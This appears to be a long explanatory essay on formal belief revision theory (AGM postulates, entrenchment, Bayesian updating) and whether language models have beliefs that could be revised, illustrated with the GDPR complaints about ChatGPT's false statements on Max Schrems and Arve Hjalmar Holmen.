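# Belief Revision in AI Systems Without Stable Beliefs

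## What does belief revision require, and what does a language model store?

Belief revision means changing what one believes in response to new information, under rules meant to keep beliefs consistent while giving up as little as possible. It became a distinct field in the mid-1980s, when two lines of work met. Computer scientists wanted procedures for updating databases whose entries could contradict each other, and philosophers wanted to determine which beliefs a rational person should give up after learning that one of them is false. Both assumed a believer with stored beliefs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions about almost anything and gets some of them wrong, but it has no list of beliefs that anyone can open and correct.

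Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, found that ChatGPT gave false birthdays for him. The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to demand that a company correct or erase false data about them, and Schrems demanded both. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused, saying it had no way to correct the data. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. noyb, which Schrems founded, took the matter to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was that figure. His demands for correction and erasure correspond closely to two operations in the theory of belief revision: replacing a false belief with a true one, and giving up a belief without replacing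 it.

Someone who wants ChatGPT to give the right date can put it in three places. A user can type it into the conversation, and the model will probably use it while that text remains in its input. This is in-context revision, which changes the answers but not the model. OpenAI can change the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds to any input. It can do this through a small targeted change (model editing) or further training on many examples (retraining). Or somebody can keep the date in a record outside the model, such as a database or a web page, and have the model read it before answering.

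A correction in one of these places may not reach the others. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and was told that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI later had ChatGPT search the web when users ask who somebody is, and the murders disappeared from its answers. noyb objects that the false material may still be in the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the model entirely. noyb infers this from how such systems work and reports no test with search turned off.

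The model may also never have contained a sentence about the murders for an engineer to delete. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, treats it as newly generated content rather than a copy of an error in the training data. Hallucinations come in more than one kind, so this account may not fit Holmen's case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now has the complaint. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* still makes the correction of false output depend on the law and on "the technical capabilities of our models".

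### What AGM theory requires

The standard theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Legal codes raise recognisably the same problem, because a legislature that repeals one provision has to decide what to do with the others that together imply it.

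AGM theory represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from a set of sentences A. A belief set K is a set that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). Nobody's actual beliefs meet this condition, since any belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them of no interest. (Whoever believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* would also have to believe that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it.) Isaac Levi, who posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s, took K to contain what a person is committed to believing, which is more than the person actually has in mind. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence in the language. A believer whose belief set becomes inconsistent therefore loses all distinction between what they believed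 and what they did not.

Three operations change a belief set. Expansion adds a sentence p, together with whatever then follows, and removes nothing:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p from K without adding its negation. The result must be a subset of K that no longer implies p. Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Expansion is mechanical, and all the difficulty lies in contraction, because there are usually several ways to stop a set of sentences from implying p. The AGM construction begins with the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, which logicians call remainders. Keeping a single remainder would lose the least information, but it turns out to have implausible results. Keeping only what all the remainders share goes too far the other way. The 1985 paper takes a middle course, in which a selection function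 γ picks out the best remainders and the believer keeps what those have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Here K ⊥ p is the set of remainders. The construction goes by the name of partial meet contraction. Revision then needs no further machinery, because of an equation known as the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise its beliefs by p, an agent first gives up any belief that p is false and then adds p. Under AGM theory, a rational revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

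| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set and contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The believer ends up believing the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in beyond what p and the old beliefs jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the old beliefs do not rule p out, the believer adds p and drops nothing. |
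| Consistency | If p is consistent, K ∗ p is consistent | Only a self-contradictory input can make the result contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, however they are worded. |

An operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if it comes from a partial meet contraction by way of the Levi identity. A believer can satisfy all six and still discard every old belief whenever new information contradicts one of them, keeping only the new information and its consequences. If this believer thought a report came from Oslo and learned that it did not, they would also lose the belief that Paris is the capital of France. Later work therefore added relevance conditions, which protect beliefs unconnected to the input, and proved them compatible with the AGM postulates.

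### One revision, step by step

Suppose a believer holds two sentences in their own right: "Smith wrote the report" (s) and "if Smith wrote it, it comes from Oslo" (s → o). Closure adds o, that the report comes from Oslo. The believer then learns that it does not. Adding ¬o immediately would produce a contradiction, so the believer follows the Levi identity and contracts by o before adding ¬o.

Deleting o alone is not enough, because s and s → o together imply it, so the believer must also give up at least one of them. If the believer gives up only s, the conditional remains, and with ¬o it implies that Smith did not write the report. If the believer gives up only the conditional, s remains, and the believer concludes that Smith wrote the report somewhere other than Oslo. Both outcomes are consistent and satisfy the six postulates, but they differ on whether Smith wrote the report. A very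 cautious believer could drop both sentences and have no view on who wrote it.

Logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up here. In Gärdenfors's version of the theory, that depends on entrenchment, a ranking of which beliefs to give up first. A belief ranks high if it is useful in inquiry and explains a lot, so a law of nature normally outranks a single observation. In the Oslo case, a believer who saw Smith's name on the title page but got the rule about Oslo from a colleague's guess would keep the belief that Smith is the author and drop the rule. If Smith has not left Oslo in years and the authorship is hearsay, the believer would keep the rule and drop the belief about authorship.

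The exact definition is a little less direct. Write p < q for "q is more entrenched than p". Leaving aside logical truths, which nobody can give up, a belief q survives contraction by p exactly when

p < (p ∨ q)

In the example, s survives contraction by o if o < (o ∨ s). The conditional s → o survives if o < (s → o), because o ∨ (s → o) is equivalent to s → o. The conjunction of o ∨ s and s → o is logically equivalent to o, and the entrenchment postulates make a conjunction as entrenched as its weaker member. So o is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two. If o ∨ s is weaker, the believer gives up s, and if s → o is weaker, the believer gives up the conditional. If they tie, the believer gives up both, like the cautious believer above.

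The conditional competes with "Smith wrote it or it comes from Oslo", rather than with plain "Smith wrote it", because of the possibilities each sentence excludes. The disjunction excludes the possibility that somebody else wrote the report elsewhere, and the conditional excludes the possibility that Smith wrote it elsewhere. If the report turns out not to come from Oslo, only these two possibilities remain, and the believer adopts whichever one seemed less far-fetched beforehand. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that the two ways of revising beliefs are equivalent in general. Ranking possible states of the world by their distance from current beliefs, and moving to the nearest ones that fit the new information, yields the same revisions as ranking sentences by entrenchment.

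### Same beliefs, different revisions

The ranking is a fact about the believer in addition to what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Let p be the claim that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and q the claim that a certain Liberal member of parliament will vote for it. Abe's basic beliefs are p and q, while Bob's are p and p ↔ q, that the member will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. The same claims follow from both sets of beliefs, so Abe and Bob would give the same answers to any questions about the party and the member.

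Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe replaces p with ¬p and still has q, so he expects the member to vote for it. Bob replaces p with ¬p and still has p ↔ q, so he now expects the member to vote against it. Nobody could have predicted this from a complete list of what each of them believed beforehand. A revision rule also needs either a ranking or a record of which beliefs rest on which. This matters for any system that people can examine only by asking it questions, because two systems could agree on every answer today and disagree after the first correction.

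Abe and Bob differ in their belief bases. A belief base is the smaller set of sentences that a believer holds in their own right, from which their other beliefs follow. Changes act on the base, and a derived belief disappears when it loses its support. Bases also handle inconsistency better than belief sets do. The bases {p, ¬p, q} and {p, ¬p, r} remain distinct even though everything follows from each, and a believer can repair an inconsistent base by removing its weakest members.

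The other respect concerns Recovery, the most disputed postulate of AGM contraction, under which giving up a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost. Suppose I read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then learn that the book is a novel. I give up the belief that she had a child at all. Later a reliable source tells me that she did have one. Recovery would restore my beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, even though I got both from a novel. If my base held only the two sentences from the book, giving up the belief that she had a child would remove both, and adding "she had a son or a daughter" would bring back only that sentence.

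The most controversial revision postulate is Success, which requires the believer to accept every input. People do not accept everything they are told, and a chatbot that did would accept any false birthday a user typed. Several later versions of the theory allow the believer to refuse an input. In one, the believer accepts a new sentence only if it has more value than the old beliefs it contradicts. Makinson proposed protecting a core of beliefs, so that the believer revises only by inputs compatible with the core. The believer can also accept part of an input. For example, a believer told that Smith wrote the report in Bergen in a single night may accept only that Smith wrote it in Bergen. All these versions need a standard for judging an input before accepting it, which plain AGM revision does not need.

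The basic theory describes a single revision. It produces a new belief set but no new ranking, which the believer needs for the next revision. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates for repeated revision. According to one of them, if the later information implies the earlier, the earlier step makes no difference. For example, learning that Jones wrote the report, and then that Jones and Berg wrote it together, should leave the believer with the same beliefs as learning only the second fact. The idea behind all four is that learning p may move the situations in which p is true up or down as a group, relative to those in which p is false, but should not change the order within either group. Many rules fit that description, and opinions differ widely on which are adequate.

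### Revising by degrees

AGM theory treats belief as all or nothing. The main alternative assigns each claim a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and changes credences by Bayesian conditioning. The credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E should equal the credence that H had, beforehand, on the supposition that E is true:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | ¬H) · P(¬H)]

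In the report example, let H be that Smith wrote the report, with a prior credence of 0.6, and let E be that the report does not come from Oslo. Smith mostly works in Oslo, so E has a probability of 0.2 if Smith is the author. The other candidates mostly work elsewhere, so E has a probability of 0.9 if Smith is not the author. The probability of both H and E is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the probability of E without H is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The total probability of E is therefore 0.48, and a believer who learns E lowers their credence in H from 0.6 to 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

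No sentence had to go. The rule that Smith's reports come from Oslo was never more than a likelihood of 0.8, and the choice that entrenchment made between two beliefs here falls out of the arithmetic. The cost is that the believer must have had all three numbers before the evidence came in. Conditioning also has trouble where AGM theory is most at home. If a believer gives a claim a credence of exactly 1, no evidence can lower it by conditioning, and evidence with a prior probability of zero leaves the formula dividing by zero. Learning that something one fully believed is false is the standard case for AGM revision. (Conditioning also raises the evidence itself to credence 1, which is too much for a blurred photograph or an unreliable witness; Richard Jeffrey devised a version for uncertain evidence.)

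Repeated revision is easier than in AGM theory, because the posterior serves as the next prior. Suppose a colleague names Smith as the author. The colleague would do this with probability 0.8 if Smith wrote the report and 0.2 if not, regardless of where the report comes from. The credence that Smith wrote it then rises from 0.25 to 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57. Taking the two pieces of evidence in the opposite order gives the same result.

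### What a language model keeps

A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are largely random. The training procedure adjusts the weights a little after the model makes its predictions, and over a very large number of sentences the model comes to favour "right", while still giving some probability to "around" and "back". The adjusted weights are what remain after training. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the text they trained on. This describes how the models store information, and language models can still reproduce some much-repeated passages word for word. The storage format matters to someone in Schrems's position because the model has no field containing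 a name and a date of birth that an engineer could overwrite.

To produce an answer, the model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

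P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the question and everything before it stand behind every term. Because of the random choice, the same question can get different answers on different occasions, without any change in the model.

Each of these probabilities is the probability of a word at a certain place in a certain text, not a credence in a claim. Suppose a model continues "The report comes from" with "Oslo" at 0.5 and "the" at 0.3. The 0.3 may include "the Oslo office", which makes the same claim as "Oslo", and "the archive", which makes a different one. The model's credence that the report comes from Oslo, if it has one, would therefore take more work to extract. The most likely next words may also not be the most accurate ones, as OpenAI warns in its privacy policy.

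Apart from its weights, a model has only its context, the text it can read while producing the current answer. In a commercial system, the context typically begins with instructions from the provider that the user does not see. Next come descriptions of the tools the model may use and instructions from whoever built the application, followed by the conversation so far, including any documents or search results that the tools have fetched. When ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer, the search results were part of its context.

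The model by itself retains nothing of a conversation between messages. OpenAI describes each request for text in its developer interface as "independent and stateless", so the application has to pass the earlier messages in again for the model to take account of them. The same holds by default for Anthropic's Claude. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full history with each request, and they can write Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves. The model has no separate memory of the conversation to compare with a forged transcript, whereas a person whose diary has been forged may remember having written something else. Anthropic now also offers, in a trial version, threads that are kept on its own servers and expire five minutes after the last request, but the model still works from the stored text.

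During a conversation, a language model also computes intermediate states for each token in its context. Engineers call these key-value states, and the model uses them to refer back to earlier tokens. Recomputing them at every turn of a long conversation takes a lot of processing, so providers save them. Of all the things a model keeps, these saved states look most like a state of mind, because they are internal, build up as the conversation proceeds, and affect what comes next.

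The cache, however, is derived entirely from the context. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, it holds these computed states rather than the tokens themselves, and the system can reuse them only where a new request begins with exactly the same text. If a word near the start changes, the model has to recompute everything after it. If the cache is lost, the model rebuilds it from the context, which takes time and money but gives the same result apart from rounding. For its recent models, OpenAI keeps an entry for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for customers who pay more. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, after which entries are promptly deleted.

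The text of a transcript relates to the cache roughly as a belief base relates to the beliefs that follow from it. Removing a sentence from a belief base also removes any belief that depended on it alone. Similarly, when a developer removes a false sentence from the start of a transcript, the cached states after it are discarded. But the model's own earlier replies remain in the transcript with the same status as the rest of the text, even though some may have relied on the false sentence. Someone has to find any that did and delete them separately.

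When a conversation ends, the model's weights are unchanged. The model can no longer access the context, and the cache is gone within minutes or hours. Anything else that remains is in records that the provider keeps outside the model. ChatGPT can save a conversation in the user's history and store short notes about the user as "memories" to use in later conversations. OpenAI may also use the conversation to train future models unless the user opts out. OpenAI says that it does not save temporary chats to the user's history, create memories from them, or train on them while they stay temporary. Users can delete saved chats and memories, which OpenAI then normally removes from its systems within 30 days, but deletion does not undo changes that training has already made to the weights.

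| | What it consists of | What can change it | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers set by training | Retraining or model editing | Remain, unaltered by the conversation |
| Context | Instructions, messages, documents, search results | Any new message, or whoever assembles the request | Gone, unless someone saved the text |
| Cached activity | States computed from weights and context | Any change in the earlier text | Expires within minutes or hours |
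| Next-token probabilities | One number for each possible next token | Any change in the weights or the context | Gone, unless someone logged them |
| Outside records | Saved chats, memories, databases, web pages | Whoever controls the record | Remain until someone deletes them |

So a correction that Schrems types into a chat lasts as long as the chat does, unless it is saved as a note in his account. Even then, the note doesn't change the answer a stranger gets when asking about his birthday. The correction may also enter the training data of a later model, but it would be one sentence among a vast number and might not outweigh whatever produced the wrong date.

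### What the theory takes for granted

AGM theory assumes that a believer starts from a prior state K, which is a set of sentences. A language model has two candidates for K, the weights alone or the weights together with a particular context, and neither is a set of sentences. To get sentences from the weights, someone has to ask a question, which supplies a context, and rewording the question changes that context. The answers may not amount to beliefs. Even if they do, Abe and Bob show that a full collection of answers would not determine how the system will respond to a correction.

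The theory also assumes that the input is identifiable. Revision is a function of a belief set and a sentence p, and somebody has to choose p before the theory can be applied. In a conversation, new information arrives mixed with instructions, quotations, fiction, jokes and the model's own earlier replies, and picking out the claim that deserves acceptance is a large part of the task. It also matters whether the new information describes an unchanged world or reports a change in it. Suppose I know that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If I learn that there is a book on it, I should conclude that there is no magazine. If I learn that somebody has just put a book on it, I should conclude nothing about the magazine, because my old belief was about the table before the change. Logicians call the second kind of belief change updating and give it different rules.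 A model whose training ended a year ago needs both kinds, because some of what it absorbed was wrong and some facts have changed since. When a user simply states a minister's name, it may not be clear which kind applies.

Belief revision also requires a rule for choosing among beliefs, such as an entrenchment ranking, a selection function, or a set of prior credences and likelihoods. Something in a model determines whether an answer follows the user's correction or the information from training, but nobody specified it as a ranking, and training does not guarantee that it is one. An entrenchment ranking has to be transitive, so if belief A gives way to B and B gives way to C, A cannot outrank C. It also has to treat logically equivalent sentences alike. A model could well favour one of two conflicting claims under one wording and the other claim under another, and finding out whether it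 does requires measurement.

Finally, belief revision requires a believer that persists, because each revision starts from the state the previous one produced. Suppose the believer in Smith's case has no memory between conversations. In one conversation, it learns that the report does not come from Oslo and lowers its credence that Smith is the author from 0.6 to 0.25. That conversation is not saved. In the next, the colleague names Smith, and the believer starts again from 0.6 and rises to 0.86. It conditioned correctly on the evidence available in each conversation, but a believer that had kept the first result would now have a credence of 0.57.

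## Do language models have beliefs that could be revised?

ChatGPT gave false birthdays for Max Schrems, but that does not mean that it believed them. A printed almanac can also contain a false birthday, even though it has no beliefs to revise when the publisher corrects the error. If a language model also has no beliefs, the rules of belief revision apply to the people who maintain it and not to the model.

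The easiest argument that language models have beliefs is too simple, according to *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024). The argument is that models seem to know the capital of France because they reliably name it, and almost all philosophers accept that whoever knows something also believes it. But a model's correct answers show only that people can learn from it. People can also learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, and the dictionary and the snow carry this information without knowing anything.

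In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it is Burundi, but he is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. The model inside BOT only works out which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone may likewise know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true.

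The example shows that predicting words differs from believing a claim, but it doesn't rule out a system that uses beliefs to predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accuse Shanahan and other sceptics of inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, not truth as such, yet humans track the truth in some matters as a by-product. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does this.

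Shanahan also argues that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world. A person with a belief about Rwanda can look at a map, ask somebody who has been there, or lose an argument about it. A bare language model can do none of these things. If Shanahan is right, nobody can establish that a model has beliefs without also establishing that it can revise them.

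In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan urges caution about when to use the word "believes", but rejects some readers' interpretation that language models are mere predictors and could never have beliefs. The word was originally used for creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water. Less caution is needed as systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code, and bodies. Commercial chatbots now have most of these, so by Shanahan's standard the word fits them better than it fitted the systems of 2022. But it fits the whole system better, not necessarily the model inside. When ChatGPT searches the web before saying who Arve Hjalmar Holmen is, the system finds something out, but the model's weights don't change.

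### States that aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some of a model's internal states represent the world, but they doubt that these states are beliefs. Not every representation is a belief, and a belief has to meet the standard of truth simply because it is a belief. Someone can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant without anything being wrong with the imagining, but someone who falsely believes it has a defective belief, even if the extra confidence helps in the kitchen.

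The internal states of a pre-trained model, which has so far learnt only to predict text, are judged by whether they help with that prediction rather than by whether they are accurate. The model may well build up a picture of the world along the way, but training favours a simpler and less accurate picture if it predicts the text better. Suppose most of the training text calls Napoleon short, although he was about average height for his time. A model that represents him as short and predicts text accordingly has made no mistake by the standard of its task. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs, however good their picture of the world is.

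They reply to this argument by pointing to the training that companies do after pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to favor answers that would be rated highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to true answers, and being true can become part of those states' function. Connecting the model to a camera could have a similar effect by making its states respond to what is in front of the camera. So could pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that just happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

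Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they themselves believe is true, so a rater who thinks Napoleon was short will mark down the correct answer. Shanahan thinks this training changes little in any case. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", about an invented politician, a raw model might continue with either a compliment or a crude insult. After training by raters told to prefer neutral answers, it might continue with "well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the model is still predicting likely words, but now they are words that raters would approve of.

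The objection about raters would also apply to children, though. They learn most of their geography from adults who reward what they themselves think is true, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs about geography. The comparison with evolution also raises a problem for the original argument. If the process that produces a state sets its standard, the standard for human beliefs should be reproduction. A defender could answer that evolution favoured accurate beliefs because accuracy helped people reproduce, and that this was enough to make truth their standard. But accuracy also helps with predicting text, so the same answer would imply that pre-trained models have beliefs. The boundary that Hofweber and colleagues draw is therefore less secure than they suggest, although training for truthfulness surely strengthens the case for belief.

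Whether a false answer is an error by a model's own standard depends on how the model was trained. A pre-trained model that repeats a false birthday found throughout its training text is doing its task well, so changing the answer does not correct an error by that standard. The same answer is an error for a model trained to be truthful. Whether such a model is also subject to rules of consistency is a separate question.

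### Belief without memory

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, object that there is no stable believer. They discuss language model agents, which add memory, tools and planning software to a language model. A normal agent remains identifiable within a session and from one session to the next. The underlying language model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, and its answer to a question may change when the question is repeated or slightly reworded. They argue that adding a memory store doesn't fix this, because the model takes in the stored text as more context and can still contradict it. Two agents may also share one model and parts of one memory, which makes it unclear where one agent ends and the other begins.

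Perrier and Bennett consider the reply that a model's weights are a kind of memory. They agree that weights retain information, but answer that researchers can hardly tell where any particular memory is stored and that the model's output is unreliable. The first point is weak, because nobody can locate Bob's belief about Burundi in his brain either. Nor does an inability to form new memories rule out belief. A person with severe amnesia, who forgets every conversation within minutes, may still believe that Paris is the capital of France, but cannot build one revision on another. Statelessness is therefore evidence against lasting revisions made in conversation, but much weaker evidence against beliefs a model may have acquired in training. Inconsistent answers are the more serious part of the objection, though how serious depends on how much consistency a belief requires.

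### What a belief requires

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, even in humans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) orders the main accounts by how much they require of a believer's internal structure.

Dispositionalism sets few requirements for belief. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people believe something if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if that belief and their others were true. A man who wants milk and believes that the shop shuts at six will set off at half past five, and he needs no sentence about closing times in his head. For a language model, the relevant dispositions would include giving the same birthday for Schrems under different wordings and using it to work out his age. The definition also relies on desires, which are harder to identify in a model. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Simon Goldstein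 and Harvey Lederman proposed in 2025 that chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt adds. Some dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be a borderline case.

This account suits belief revision because dispositions cover what someone would say in circumstances that have not yet arisen, including after a correction. Abe and Bob gave the same answers until they learned that the Liberal Party would not support the subsidy, but their dispositions differed all along. The ranking that a revision rule needs could therefore exist in a model's dispositions without being written down anywhere. Finding it would take a great many trial corrections.

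Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this to cases where a model uses a new name to refer to something. The model cannot have taken the reference from its training text if nobody had used the name that way before. They argue that beliefs and intentions explain this use of the name more easily than the details of the model's implementation do, and interpretationists should take that as evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions.

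A common objection to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if its behaviour can be interpreted that way, is that almost anything could qualify. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. A thermometer, for example, might seem to believe that it is warm. Daniel Dennett's answer was that a system has beliefs only where ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by using the term quasi-beliefs. A system has these if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour in terms of belief, whether or not the beliefs are real. A blog post, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether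 a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Belief revision can probably be studied without settling this, since one quasi-belief can contradict another and be replaced by it.

Representationalism, probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, requires more. It holds that a system believes something only if it has an internal state with that content, and that state helps cause its behaviour. Jerry Fodor added that common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires should be largely true of such states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find such states in the characters of Smallville, a simulated town in which software records each character's experiences as English sentences and a language model reads the relevant ones when planning the character's day. One character had the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, so it invited all the other residents and asked what activities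 they would like. The recorded sentences have content and guide the characters' behaviour, so they easily meet Fodor's conditions.

But those sentences are in a file outside the model. If a model has no such file, a representationalist has to look for the contents in its internal activity, where they need not take the form of sentences. A map, for example, represents Oslo as south of Trondheim without stating it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, but they find the evidence about models' dispositions to act less decisive.

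Human beliefs are not obviously stored sentences either. Most people believe that Oslo weighs less than the Moon, though few have thought about it. Fodor held that people think in an inner language, and someone might derive the belief about Oslo from sentences stored in that language. Dispositionalists think the belief requires no stored sentences. AGM theory is compatible with both views, at least on Isaac Levi's reading, because its belief set contains what a believer is committed to, not what is in their head. The lack of a list of stored sentences is therefore a weak argument that a model has no beliefs, though it is a serious obstacle for an engineer who wants to correct the model.

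Those who favour ascribing beliefs to language models disagree about how much else to ascribe to them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest position that it is sometimes right to ascribe undemanding mental states, such as beliefs, and that doing so does not imply consciousness or a rich mental life. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2025 manuscript *Going Whole Hog* defends AI cognition much more broadly, though it too takes no position on consciousness.

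### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting them fail. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks is likelier by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is, but a model has no use for the dollar. Researchers with access to a model can, however, read every number in it, alter some of them and start again from the same state, which nobody can do with a person. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activity. Because a probe may pick up something other than belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that a representation can satisfy to varying degrees.

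Accuracy means that the probe's readings should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Ascribing beliefs to a model is supposed to help explain why it performs so well, and widespread false beliefs would not explain that. The test questions need settled answers, which excludes much of economics and philosophy. But on settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, and the probe may be detecting one of those instead.

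A coherent representation assigns the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite values to a claim and its negation. It also extends to compound sentences, so if it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should cover the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not assign high probability to both. Some early probes failed badly when the test sentences contained "not". Passing would not have been enough to show belief, because other things can be coherent too. The Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are mostly coherent.

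Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or people. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them without knowing how it represented truth in each one. A model that now seems to fail this requirement might meet it when tested with better instruments.

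The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the model's answers. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. In general, the effect of such a change is harder to predict because it depends on the system's aims. For example, a liar and an honest adviser benefit equally from true beliefs but will say different things.

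Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think the methods that look for beliefs inside models are too fragile, and want researchers to start from behaviour. The criterion of use partly addresses their concern, since a representation that has no effect on the model's behaviour would fail it.

None of the four criteria concerns how beliefs change. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but don't yet require it, partly because philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, and they hesitate to demand any stability when training changes the weights. This is a large gap for belief revision, because a representation could meet all four criteria now and disappear three messages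 later for no good reason, leaving no reliable state to revise.

### Whose beliefs they would be

If language models have beliefs, which changes count as revision depends on what holds those beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the trained model as a candidate because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

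That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the provider switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think that a switch brings in a new mind, and illustrate this with a rhyme. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An internal feature for "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the second line. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words without the plan to end on "rabbit", and might have ended on "habit". The same could happen to a belief, since a new model can read that the report does not come from Oslo and draw a different conclusion about Smith than the first model would have.

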